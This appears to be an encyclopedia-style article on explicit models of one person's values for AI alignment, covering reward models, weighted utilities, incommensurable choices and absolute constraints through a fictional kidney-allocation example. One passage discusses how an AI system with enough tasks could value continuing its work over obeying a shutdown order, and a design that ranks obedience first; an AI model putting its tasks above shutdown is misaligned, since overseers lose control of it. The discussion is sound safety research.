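# Formal representations of individual human values and their use in AI alignment

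## What an explicit model of one person's values is

A value model is any representation of what one person cares about that a machine can use. An AI system that answers someone's mail, plans their travel or advises on their medical care needs one, because no list of instructions covers every case it will meet. Engineers can leave the model in the learned parameters of a neural network, where nobody can read it, or they can write it out as principles, rules, trade-off rates and prohibitions. A model written out this way is an explicit value model, and each part has a meaning that the person can read, dispute and change. The subject is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, and it draws heavily on decision theory, psychology and moral philosophy.

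### One decision, four kinds of statement

A hospital asks Ana, who has no medical training, which of two patients should get a donated kidney. Patient A would gain 12 years of life from the transplant and has no dependents. Patient B would gain 8 years and has two dependents. Ana picks B. When the hospital asks how she thinks about such cases, she makes four statements.

| Part of the model | Ana's statement |
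|---|---|
| Principle: what counts for or against an action | A kidney should do as much good as it can, including good to the people who rely on the patient. |
| Decision rule: a procedure that turns the facts of a case into a choice | Count only whether a patient has dependents, not how many. |
| Trade-off rate: how much of one good she would give up for another | Having dependents counts for as much as five more years of life. |
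| Absolute constraint: a requirement that nothing can outweigh | Never give a kidney to someone who paid to move up the list. |

The trade-off rate decides this case. Ana's rule counts only whether a patient has dependents, not how many, so B's two dependents add five years in total. B scores 8 + 5 = 13 and gets the kidney over A, who scores 12. At a rate of three years, B would score 11 and A would get the kidney; at four, the two would tie. The principle could not decide the case alone because it gives no amounts. The constraint does not affect the result because neither patient paid. If B had paid, A would get the kidney regardless of B's score.

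Ana is fictional, but real people reason much like her. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about kidney allocation. Some considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many, and one explained that the suffering is enormous whether one child loses a parent or two do. Keswani and colleagues add that fairness can be a moral constraint for some people and a more flexible factor for others.

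### Values and preferences

A preference, such as "B rather than A", ranks one option over another without giving a reason. A value is something a person treats as worth pursuing or respecting across many situations, as Ana treats the welfare of a patient's family. Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* and place goals between preferences and values. A goal is what someone wants to achieve in a particular task, in service of one or more values, and an observer cannot always infer the value from the goal.

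One value can lead to different acts. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate websites, gives the example of a shopper who holds the value of universalism, roughly a concern for all people and for nature. That shopper might support a local business, choose an eco-friendly product or buy the item that lasts longest. A preference for vegan options, by contrast, is specific enough that the agent can act on it by ticking a filter.

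*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls preference a "thin" concept, because it carries no information beyond one option being better. On this account, people construct preferences from reasons and values, so a system that stores only the preference loses the information it would need in a new case. Suppose Ana's neighbour Ben also picks B, but counts each dependent as two and a half years. His total for B is also 13. Ana and Ben have the same preference on this first pair, but they disagree once there is a patient C, with 4 years to gain and five dependents. Ana scores C at 9 and would still choose B, while Ben scores C at 16.5 and would give C the kidney.

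A defender of preferences can argue that if we record Ana's ranking of every possible pair of patients, we don't need her reasons, because the ranking already fixes every choice. This is right in principle, but nobody can compile the full list, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a long list of comparisons takes up a lot of space and gives little or no guidance on new options. In practice engineers use a compact formula, and using any formula means assuming something about how the ranking extends to cases nobody asked Ana about.

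The same gap can occur in ordinary office work. In an example from Hegemann and colleagues, a digital assistant handles the mail of someone who values consistency and has refused thesis extensions before. A student asks for one after a family emergency, and the assistant sends a polite refusal. Its owner would have said yes, because in an emergency this severe, care for the student outweighs consistency. The assistant had all the precedents but lacked the value the owner uses to decide when to depart from them.

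### Reward models and the Bradley–Terry formula

IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, observes that most AI systems in large-scale use rest on the assumption that if they follow human preferences, they will also follow human values. The clearest case is the reward model, the component that turns human judgements into a training signal for chatbots. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the basic process, in which developers train a language model to follow requests, collect people's preferences between answers, and train a reward model on those preferences. They then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model. This process is now one part of a longer training process.

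The model is learned from pairwise comparisons, in which a person chooses between two options. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to write to a professor about a late assignment. One answer suggests an apology, an explanation and a new deadline. The other suggests writing that the student was busy and that professors have to deal with it. A human labeller marks the first as better, and the reward model must learn to give it the higher score.

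The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two options, the probability that a person chooses B is

$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{e^{r(B)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(B) - r(A))}}$$

The formula follows from a simple model of choice. Each option has a fixed score, the person perceives that score plus random noise, and the person picks whichever option looks higher at that moment. The noise on each option is independent and follows the standard Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve. Training finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

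With Ana's totals of 13 and 12, the difference is 1, and the formula gives a 73% chance that she picks B. Equal scores would give 50%, and a difference of 4 would give 98%. Adding 100 to both totals leaves the chance unchanged, because only differences predict choices. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that the absolute value of such a score "has no intrinsic probabilistic meaning". To give the scores definite values, an analyst has to fix the score of one reference option. One year of life need not equal one unit of score, so a common version of the model multiplies the difference by a constant that measures how consistently the person chooses. With a constant of 0.5, Ana's chance of picking B falls from 73% to 62%. At zero it is 50%, and it approaches 100% as the constant grows.

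This mathematics allows for scores that people can interpret. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, build models in two stages. Rules first simplify each fact about a patient, for instance by reducing the number of dependents to "none" or "any". A fixed formula, which can be Bradley–Terry, then combines the results. Ana could inspect such a model line by line. In a standard reward model, a neural network computes the score directly from the request and the answer, without giving reasons. *CDRRM* (2026), a paper on generating scoring criteria, describes these models as effective for ranking but inherently opaque.

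They also obscure differences between kinds of values. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI asked labellers to consider whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) notes that the training combined these judgements into a single reward signal, which doesn't distinguish a deep moral commitment from a passing taste. Since the labels come from many people, the result is not a model of any one person's values.

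Some newer reward models give reasons for their scores. In rubric-guided training, the reward is a weighted sum of scores on written criteria, according to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), so a reader can see which criteria raised or lowered the total. This form is close to an explicit value model, although the criteria usually describe a good answer to a given request rather than one person's values. Other systems write a critique before they give a score, but *RubricBench* (2026) warns that these critiques can be rationalisations of a biased judgement. *Open Rubric System* (2026) reports that single-number reward models remain the standard.

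### Preferences, plain text and "thick" models

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the ways of representing values into three classes. One class, preferentist models, consists of rankings or of utility functions, which give preferred options higher numbers. These models only have to meet formal conditions such as transitivity, which requires someone who ranks A above B and B above C to rank A above C. Reward models and the matching systems behind kidney exchanges belong to this class. Edelman and colleagues object that a ranking mixes values with impulse buys, social pressure and addiction, and that it cannot record the reasons for a preference. For example, it can show that Ana ranks B above A, but not that she does so for the sake of B's family.

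Values-as-text means writing values down in ordinary language without assuming any particular structure, as developers do in prompts and in the "constitutions" that guide some chatbots. Ana's entry might read "be fair, and think of the families". Anyone can read and edit such text, but it can be hard to apply. Edelman and colleagues imagine a student who asks for the answers to a take-home exam, and a chatbot instructed to be helpful. Giving the answers, refusing so that the student learns, and explaining the concepts could each count as helpful, and the instruction doesn't specify which is right. Free text can also include political slogans, which may or may not reflect something the writer values.

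Thick models of value specify what can count as a value and how values connect with each other and with reasons. *Full-Stack Alignment* compares them to a grammar, which constrains how people build sentences but leaves them free to choose what to say. A thick model of Ana might record that dependents matter to her because a child suffers greatly when a parent dies, and that this holds for one child as much as for two. Some proposals exclude aims that are only means to something else, such as acquiring wealth. One of these proposals uses values cards, which are short records of what a person attends to when choosing. How well these approaches work is largely unknown. Edelman and colleagues favour thick models, but their own comparison lists them as "still mostly theoretical", with few existing implementations.

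Their classes do not match the distinction between explicit and hidden models. Ana's five-year rate is part of a utility function, so it is preferentist, but she can still read it and say that it should be three. People can read a sentence of plain text but may not be able to see how a language model applies it. A usable explicit model could well take parts from all three classes.

### How alignment researchers use the word "values"

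Much of the field has not settled what it means by values. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, a team led from Google Research, started with four highly cited papers on learning from human preferences. They collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them and kept the 94 in which value alignment was a central concern. At least two annotators read each paper and answered 13 questions about it. Of the 94 papers, 79% neither defined nor described values. While 82% used preferences in place of values, 9% started from principles. Most (87%) relied on utility maximisation, in which a system aims to make a single number as large as possible.

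These percentages come from a sample that probably leans towards preferences, because the four starting papers all deal with them and papers that cite those four will tend to do so too. Smart and colleagues also acknowledge that utility maximisation is inherent in this kind of training. The paper's summary gives an average agreement between annotators of around 85%, but the fifteen items in its reliability table average about 70%. On whether a paper defines value, annotators agreed 75% of the time, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.22. Kappa tends to be low when most answers are the same, as they were here, and 79% is well above half, so the broad finding probably stands. *Understanding the process of human AI value alignment*, a separate review of 172 papers, starts from a similar complaint, that researchers often use "value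 alignment" imprecisely.

Because of this vagueness, a company could sell Ana's hospital a system "aligned with her values" and mean only that it usually picks the patient she would pick.

### What a good model would have to do

*Desiderata for a Model of Human Values* (Sotala, 2015) is an early attempt to set standards for a model of one person's values. The model should fit what psychologists know about people and make testable predictions. It should also handle inner conflict (an addict may want a drug and want not to want it), values that change, and dilemmas that did not exist when the person formed those values. Sotala applied these standards to a proposal that equated a person's values with a reward function inferred from behaviour, and judged the proposal too general to test and apparently unable to represent conflict.

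For explicit models the evidence has to answer five questions:

- Can the model express the person's values? Ana's needs room for a yes-or-no rule and for a prohibition that no number of years can buy off.
- Can anyone learn it from her, with questions she is able to answer and in the time she is willing to give?
- Does it predict her choices between patients she has not yet considered?
- Does she recognise it as hers when she reads it?
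- Does the AI system act on it?

Success on one question does not guarantee success on the next. A neural network might predict Ana's choices very well but contain nothing she could recognise. She might also approve every line of a written profile that the AI then ignores. Hegemann and colleagues found some sign that users themselves separate the last two questions. They asked 607 people to rate scenarios in which AI systems behaved more or less in line with a user's values. The ratings fell into two groups, one about whether the system seemed to understand what matters to the user and the other about whether its actions reflected what matters to the user. A further sample of 259 people showed the same division. Both groups of ratings measure perception, though, and a user who feels well served may not have seen everything the system did.

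## Trade-offs written as weights

Ana values having dependents at five years of life, and decision analysts have a standard way to write down a rate like that. They score each option on everything that matters to the person, multiply each score by a weight and add up the results. The classic account of this method, multi-attribute utility, is Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1993), which first appeared in 1976. People usually weigh advantages and disadvantages informally, as Keeney noted in *Preference Models of Environmental Impact*, and a utility function puts that weighing into numbers. The simplest version is additive:

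$$U(x) = w_1u_1(x_1) + w_2u_2(x_2) + \dots + w_nu_n(x_n)$$

Here *x*₁ is the option's level on the first attribute, such as years of life gained. The function *u*₁ turns that level into a score from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and *w*₁ is the attribute's weight. The weights add up to 1.

Suppose an analyst at the hospital builds such a model for Ana before hearing her rule that only the presence of dependents counts. The analyst expects transplants to add at most 20 years and patients to have at most four dependents, so divides years by 20 and dependents by 4. With weights of 0.6 for years and 0.4 for dependents, the two patients score as follows.

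| Patient | Years | Dependents | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0 | 0.6 × 12/20 + 0.4 × 0/4 = 0.36 |
| B | 8 | 2 | 0.6 × 8/20 + 0.4 × 2/4 = 0.44 |

B has the higher score and gets the kidney. Each year adds 0.03 to a score and each dependent adds 0.1, so one dependent offsets 3⅓ years. The scores are so close that the Bradley–Terry formula gives only a 52% chance that Ana would choose B. If the analyst multiplies score differences by 10, to represent a person who chooses fairly consistently, the chance rises to 69%.

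Adding scores assumes that the attributes do not interact. For example, suppose a coin toss decides who gets the kidney. Under one scheme, heads means a patient with 20 years to gain and four dependents, and tails means a patient with no years to gain and no dependents. Under another, heads means 20 years and no dependents, and tails means no years and four dependents. Both schemes give the same chance of each number of years and each number of dependents, so the additive formula values both at 0.5. Ana may disagree, because she values a patient's extra years more when the patient has children to raise. The additive formula fits her choices under risk only if she is indifferent between the two schemes in every such pair, a condition called additive independence. For choices without risk and with at least three attributes, a weaker condition is enough, along with some technical ones. The way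 she trades some attributes against each other must not depend on the levels of the rest.

When additive independence fails, analysts can sometimes add a term that multiplies the two scores. This lets years count for more when a patient has dependents, but no single exchange rate then holds for all patients, which makes the model harder for Ana to check.

### Asking about swings

To find the weights, the analyst asks Ana to picture a patient at the bottom of both scales, with no years to gain and no dependents, and to choose one attribute to raise from worst to best. She chooses years, and the analyst gives that swing 100 points. The analyst then asks how many points the swing from no dependents to four is worth by comparison, and she answers 67. Dividing each number by the total of 167 gives weights of about 0.6 for years and 0.4 for dependents.

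The question has to mention both ends of the scale because a weight measures the value of the whole swing. If the analyst had allowed for up to 40 years and kept the same weights, one dependent would have offset 6⅔ years. Keeping the rate at 3⅓ years per dependent would require weights of 0.75 and 0.25. British government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, calls swing weighting the critical element of the method because it takes account of both the importance of a criterion and the gap between the best and worst options on it.

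Asking people directly how important something is works less well. *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives in Multiattribute Utility* (Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt, 1978) addresses the complaint that such ratings ignore the range of the options. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* reports two experiments that compared direct ratings with swing weights and with weights derived from trade-off questions. The direct ratings did not change with the range, although the theory requires them to. An assistant that asks its user to rate the importance of family from 1 to 10 therefore gets a number that looks like a weight but implies no particular trade-off.

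### How Ana could dispute the 3⅓

Few people have an opinion on whether 0.4 is the right weight, but an exchange rate is easier to dispute. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a value trade-off as how much a person must gain on one objective to make up for doing worse on another. The 3⅓ years are such a trade-off.

Ana could first say that the figure should be five. The analyst can then set both weights to 0.5, but this makes four dependents offset 20 years. Ana objects again, since she never meant to count dependents one by one. No choice of weights can satisfy her, because the problem is the scale. The analyst has to replace "number divided by 4" with a score of 0 for no dependents and 1 for any. With weights of 0.8 for years and 0.2 for dependents, having dependents is then worth five years, and B beats A by 0.52 to 0.48.

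The five-year figure could also be wrong. Keeney describes 12 mistakes that people often make when they state trade-offs, so the analyst should test her figure on cases close to the five-year limit. For example, the analyst could ask whether she would choose a parent with 8 years to gain over someone else with 12 years and 11 months to gain. If she hesitates, the analyst should reconsider the figure with her.

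### Learning the scales and the weights

Interviews like this take time, and someone still has to decide how to score each attribute. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) try to learn both the scales and the weights from examples. In their framework, a value such as sustainability is at first only a label. An alignment function gives it meaning in one domain by assigning each option a number for how well it serves the value. The grounding function is the list of these alignment functions, one per value. A person's value system is a ranking of the options based on that grounding. The method represents this ranking as a weighted sum of the alignment numbers.

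Their example has two car routes and two values, efficiency (measured by time) and sustainability (measured by fuel). Scores closer to zero are better. The city route scores −1.8 for time and −2.0 for fuel, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. If a driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the totals are −5.6 for the city and −5.4 for the motorway. The driver therefore takes the motorway, even though it is slower. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that such results depend on the units. If we measured time in units half the size, the time scores would double and the same weights would favour the city route, which is another instance of the range problem.

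The framework assumes that everyone shares the grounding and that only the weights are personal. This makes two people's weights comparable, but Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept that the assumption may fail in multicultural societies. It would also fail between neighbours like Ana and Ben, who disagree about what serving a patient's family means, since he counts each dependent and she doesn't.

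The algorithm learns in two stages. In the first, it receives pairs of action sequences, such as two drives across a city, each with a number between 0 and 1 for how much better one sequence serves a given value than the other. The number comes from the Bradley–Terry formula, used here to measure degree rather than probability. The algorithm trains a neural network to produce scores that reproduce these numbers. If exact degrees are unavailable, it could learn from people's ratings of each sequence on a scale.

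The degrees matter because a weighted sum depends on the spacing between scores as well as their order. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) prove this with a small example in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*. A person ranks option 1 above option 2 and option 2 above option 3. On two values, option 1 scores (1, 0) and option 2 scores (0, 1). If option 3 scores (0.3, 0.3), weights of 0.6 and 0.4 reproduce the ranking. If it scores (0.3, 0.7), no weights can, although the order of the three options on each value is the same.

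The second stage uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from behaviour what someone is trying to maximise. The algorithm starts with arbitrary weights and computes how an agent with those weights would act. It then compares how often this agent and the observed agent would take each action in each situation, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference.

The 2026 paper tests the method in two simulations. In one, a firefighter in a burning high-rise balances professionalism (good firefighting practice) against proximity (saving as many lives as possible, even at great risk). For six simulated firefighters with different priorities, the algorithm recovered every weight to within 0.002. The learned models matched the originals on over 99% of 1,000 random pairs of action sequences.

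The other simulation uses a map of 714 road segments in Shanghai and three values: sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The learned models reproduced the routes of ten simulated drivers and ranked at least 95% of random pairs correctly, but some of the weights were wrong. For a driver whose true weights were 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, the algorithm returned 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Fast roads also tend to save fuel on this map, so quite different weights lead to the same routes. A model could therefore predict a real person's driving almost perfectly and still attribute to them a concern for the environment that they do not have.

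These simulated agents all maximised a weighted sum, so the tests show that the method can find such weights where they exist, but not that people have them. The tests also made the task easier by giving the algorithm 7,000 to 10,000 graded comparisons for each value and the agents' complete decision policies instead of a sample of their behaviour.

### A test on real train journeys

The 2025 paper uses real choices from a survey in which 388 people in Switzerland each chose between two train routes nine times. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assumed that three values guided the travellers: saving time, saving money and comfort. They defined these values themselves. A route counted as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter interval between trains. If one route had fewer changes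 but the other had a shorter interval, the model could rank either as more comfortable.

| Model | Share of choices it fits |
|---|---|
| One set of weights for everyone | 80.7% |
| Three groups, each with its own weights | 84.5% |
| Reward model with no readable values | 96.4% |

The single set of weights put almost all the weight on comfort, possibly because comfort was the only value whose definition the model could partly adjust. With three groups, about 262 people fell into a group that cared mostly about comfort, 88 into one that cared mostly about time and 38 into one that cared about cost. The algorithm had no data on trip purpose, but business travellers were more than twice as common in the time group as in the whole sample, and shoppers were nearly twice as common in the cost group. This is decent evidence that the weights reflect something real about the travellers. However, each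 person gets the weights of the group that fits them best rather than weights of their own.

In the last row of the table, a single reward model for all 388 people, with no allowance for individual differences, fits far better than three sets of readable weights. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that people's choices are too complex for a linear weighting of simple values. Overfitting may explain part of the gap, since all three figures measure fit to recorded choices rather than accuracy on new ones. In another run, the researchers removed the mechanism that keeps the alignment scores consistent with the definitions of the values. One set of weights then fitted 89.5% of choices, but its "time" score agreed with actual travel times in only 64% of comparisons. The fit had improved because the "time" score no longer had to track travel time, and someone reading the weights could not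 have known this.

### When neither option is better and they are not equal

Weighted sums have a deeper problem that better data would not fix. They rank every pair of options, which people may not do. Suppose Ana has to choose between patient D, who would gain 15 years and has no dependents, and patient E, who would gain 5 years and has three. The analyst's original model scores both at 0.45, and Ana has no preference between them. The doctors then raise their estimate of D's gain by one month. If Ana considered D and E equally good, the extra month should make her prefer D, but she still has no preference.

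Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument, and Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang are among those who made it well known. If D and E are equal and the improved D is better than D, then the improved D must be better than E. Ana denies that it is, so D and E are not equal. Neither is better, so they are incommensurable. Raz concludes that such options cannot be compared, while Chang argues that they can stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". On either view, no utility function, additive or otherwise, can represent what Ana thinks about D and E, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

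Years and dependents can still sometimes be compared, as Ana does easily with A and B. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, points out that incommensurability is a relation between options, not between the objectives behind them. A shopper can be indifferent between two baskets of apples and oranges even though the fruits differ in kind. The publisher of *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* can therefore advertise it without contradiction as a guide to trade-offs "between incommensurable objectives".

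A sceptic can reply that Ana does have a preference but hasn't worked out what it is. Wang answers with Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Wang argues that the choice would be hard even if the student could predict exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer. That seems right, but the sceptic can say that the student still wouldn't know his own values. Wang calls the sceptic's view a minority position and doesn't try to refute it.

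Some also argue that gaps in a ranking are irrational because they leave a person open to exploitation. Say the hospital plans to treat D with the extra month. An adviser suggests E instead, and Ana, who has no preference between the two, agrees. The adviser then suggests D without the extra month, and she agrees again. After two switches that seemed harmless, a patient has lost a month of life. Drawing on recent work in decision theory, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a person can prevent this by never accepting an option worse than one they have already turned down. Ana would then refuse the second switch. They add that many decision theorists no longer consider a complete ranking a requirement of rationality, and that experiments have found incomplete preferences in real people.

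### What else a utility function leaves out

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' critique extends beyond incomplete preferences, and parts of it apply directly to learned weights. A model that adds up rewards step by step, as the route model does for each road segment, cannot easily represent the value of keeping a promise. A promise made last week affects today's action only if the model's description of today includes it. Some values are also harder to measure than fuel. To judge whether an action was helpful, an observer must work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action got them closer to it. Weights, like bare preferences, also leave out the reasons behind them.

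Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling decisions in three steps. A person first evaluates the options separately on each value. They then commensurate, or work out how the values compare in this context, and may leave some pairs unranked. Finally, they decide using whatever ranking they have. The weighted sum is a special case in which the second step always succeeds. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that this step often succeeds in narrow tasks, where people are usually willing to trade their values off. Kidney allocation could be such a task, since someone has to get the kidney. The step is less likely to succeed when a general assistant advises on careers or emigration. One of their examples is a choice between a democratic country with a serious risk of poverty and a secure life without political freedom.

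More broadly, they propose aligning an assistant with the standards appropriate to its role rather than with the user's preferences. Wang objects that this still leaves hard choices, because the standards of a role can also conflict.

Wang objects that current AI agents cannot detect hard choices. Engineers have two basic ways of handling several objectives. A weighted sum always produces a winner or a tie. Pareto optimisation discards any option that another option beats on one objective and at least matches on the rest. This avoids weights but keeps far too many options. Wang notes that preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake would both survive, since each does better on some objective. In Ana's case, the method keeps both A and B, where she has a clear preference, and both D and E, where she has none, so it treats the two pairs alike. A chatbot can describe a choice as hard,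 but Wang regards this as predicting what a person would write, not weighing the options.

### Keeping several weightings

The best reply to this objection is to keep the weights but drop the assumption that only one set is correct. Wang builds on a theory by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who hold that two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one. An agent could store several weightings, each a reasonable way to balance the person's values, and rank one option above another only when it ranks higher under every weighting.

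Suppose Ana accepts any weight on years from 0.55 to 0.65, with the rest going to dependents on the analyst's original scale. One dependent is then worth between 2.7 and 4.1 years. To prefer B to A, she has to value a dependent at more than 2 years. Every weighting in her range meets that threshold, so the model ranks B above A. To prefer E to D, she has to value a dependent at more than 3⅓ years. Only some of her weightings meet that threshold, so the model leaves the pair unranked. Adding a month to D still leaves them unranked. D would need about two and a quarter more years to rank higher under every weighting. The model now passes the small-improvement test, and Ana can still understand it. She would probably find a range of 2.7 to 4.1 years easier to accept than a figure of exactly 3⅓.

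Engineers already use ranges of weights when they are unsure which weight is right. The calculation can look much the same when a range represents incommensurability, but Wang stresses that the meaning is different. Asking Ana more questions should narrow a range that reflects uncertainty, but would not change one that reflects incommensurability. An assistant needs to know which kind of range it has, and people may find it hard to tell "I can't rank these" from "I'm not sure" or "they're equal".

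Wang offers the scheme as a concept and has not built or tested it. The scheme also leaves open what the agent should do about D and E when the model cannot rank them. The agent can hand the decision back to Ana, which makes sense for a decision about a kidney but not for a self-driving car that has to act at once. It can pick at random, which seems wrong when so much is at stake. Or it can revise its own priorities until it prefers one option, as people sometimes do when they think through a hard choice. According to Wang, no current system can do this the way people do, and it may not be safe to build one that can.

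The weightings can also all agree and still be wrong. Every weighting in Ana's range ranks a patient with 4 years to gain and four dependents above A. Ana's own rule scores this patient 9 and A 12, so she would give the kidney to A. The weightings all make the same mistake because they share the analyst's scale.

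## Absolute constraints and strict priorities

A weighted sum can't express Ana's fourth statement, that nobody who paid to move up the list should get a kidney. However much weight she gave to bribery, enough years of life would outweigh it. Engineers have three main ways to represent an absolute rule like this.

A filter removes every patient who paid and scores the rest. A lexicographic ordering keeps all the patients but compares them first on whether they paid, and uses the scores only to break ties. Dictionaries order words the same way, comparing the second letters only if the first letters match. A penalty subtracts a large fixed amount, say 100 years, from the score of anyone who paid.

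If transplants add at most 20 years, no patient can score more than 25 under Ana's rule. So if only the patients' own scores count, the three methods agree whenever exactly one of the two patients has paid. They can differ when both have paid, or when a bribe also benefits other patients.

| Case | Filter | Lexicographic ordering | Penalty of 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| B paid, A did not | A | A | A |
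| Both paid | Nobody | B | B |
| B paid by funding ten more transplants, each worth 12 years; A did not pay | A | A | B |

In the second case the filter leaves no candidates, and the kidney goes to waste unless someone has written a fallback. If giving the kidney to nobody were itself an option, it would also rank first under the other two methods, because it rewards no bribe. In the third case B scores 13 + 120 − 100 = 33, so a rich patient can offset the penalty with money.

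Strict priority works for bribery but not for the rest of Ana's model. If years of life rank first, A gets the kidney because A would gain 12 years and B only 8, and dependents matter only when two patients would gain exactly the same time. If dependents rank first, B gets the kidney, but a parent who would gain a week would also be chosen over someone without dependents who would gain 20 years. Neither ordering can treat dependents as worth five years of life.

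### Why a single number is not enough

For one kidney, and with all the facts known, any penalty above 25 gives exactly the same ordering as the lexicographic rule. The two differ once chance is involved. Expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, averages the utilities of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Its continuity axiom requires that, for any three outcomes a person ranks as best, middle and worst, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

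Suppose Ana's best outcome is that an honest patient gains 12 years, the middle one is that an honest patient gains 8, and the worst is that a briber gets the kidney. If the worst outcome has a utility of −100, a gamble between the best and worst outcomes is as good as a certain 8 years when the chance of the worst is 3.6%. With a utility of −1,000,000, that chance falls to about four in a million but stays above zero. If Ana's "never" is strict, no such gamble is exactly as good as the certain 8 years. Any chance of rewarding a bribe makes the gamble worse, and without that chance the patient is certain to gain 12 years, which is better.

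In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith doubts that morality requires continuity, because many people think nobody should risk a severe harm for a minor benefit, however small the risk. Without the continuity axiom, ordinary utility numbers can't represent these priorities. Smith shows that giving the severe harm a utility of minus infinity doesn't work either, using the example of a doctor with three drugs that would cure a fatal disease but have a 20%, a 1% and a one-in-100-million chance of killing the patient. Any positive chance of an infinite loss is an infinite expected loss, so all three drugs come out equal and the doctor may pick any of them.

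A list of numbers, or vector, avoids this. Each option gets one number per level of priority, and the comparison runs

$$x \succ y \ \text{ if } \ v_1(x) > v_1(y), \ \text{ or if } \ v_1(x) = v_1(y) \ \text{ and } \ v_2(x) > v_2(y)$$

An honest A is worth (0, 12) and a B who paid is worth (−1, 13), so A ranks higher because its first number is larger. Under risk, each level has its own expected value. The doctor's drugs score −0.2, −0.01 and −0.00000001 on the first level, so the safest drug ranks highest.

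Mathematicians call such utilities non-Archimedean. Under the Archimedean property, any quantity, however small, exceeds any other if it is added up enough times. These utilities lack that property, because no number of years adds up to one bribe. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, arrive at the same structure by asking how to make an AI system shut down when a person tells it to, however much useful work this interrupts. Engineers could add a bonus for obeying, but it would have to exceed everything the system could gain by carrying on. A system with more tasks has more to gain, so no fixed finite bonus is enough for every number of tasks. With an infinite bonus, the system could no longer compare its tasks, because infinity plus 8 is the same as infinity plus 12. Benavoli and colleagues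 prove that a vector with obedience on the first level and the task on the second gives the right ranking in every case.

Another approach is to keep the numbers finite and give each further unit of the lesser good less weight. If each further patient counted for half as much as the one before, the total benefit to any number of patients would stay below a fixed limit, and the penalty for a bribe could be set above that limit. The tenth patient's 12 years would then count for about a week, and Smith objects that this puts a different value on different people's wellbeing.

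### When Ana is not sure who paid

So far we have assumed that Ana knows who paid. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, ask what an absolute prohibition requires of someone who is unsure whether an act falls under it. In their example, a skier is about to kill several people, perhaps intentionally, and killing the skier would save them. The absolutist they consider forbids killing the skier if the threat is unintentional.

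Investigators at Ana's hospital can only estimate the probability that a patient paid. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) describes three policies for such cases and finds a serious fault in each.

Under zero tolerance, Ana refuses any patient who might have paid. Nearly every patient might have, so this filter leaves nobody to choose. A lexicographic ordering does select someone, but it ranks a patient with a 1% chance of having paid and a month to gain above a patient with a 1.1% chance, 20 years to gain and children. Small differences in suspicion, rather than medical benefit, would decide almost every case.

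Under maximal tolerance, the rule applies only to patients who certainly paid. The investigators are never certain, so the rule never applies.

A threshold, though it looks more sensible, can permit each of two acts but forbid doing both. Suppose Ana forbids any act with more than an 8% chance of rewarding a bribe. Two kidneys arrive, and the best candidate for each has a 5% chance of having paid a bribe, independently of the other. She may approve either transplant, whatever she does about the other. But the chance that at least one rewards a bribe is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, so she may not approve both. Huemer finds this paradoxical, since two acts that are each right regardless of the other should be right together. The rule also gives Ana no way to decide which patient to turn down.

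Defenders of thresholds can reply that the limit was always meant to cover the running total. But even if each patient had only a 0.1% chance of having paid, the 84th transplant would take the total past 8%, and Ana would have to stop. Huemer makes this point about criminal trials: a society that convicts people only when it is almost sure of their guilt will still, over millions of trials, punish someone innocent. It is also unclear whose acts belong in the total. Counting her colleagues' approvals would let their decisions use up Ana's allowance, but leaving them out could mean that two members of the same committee need different standards of proof for the same patient.

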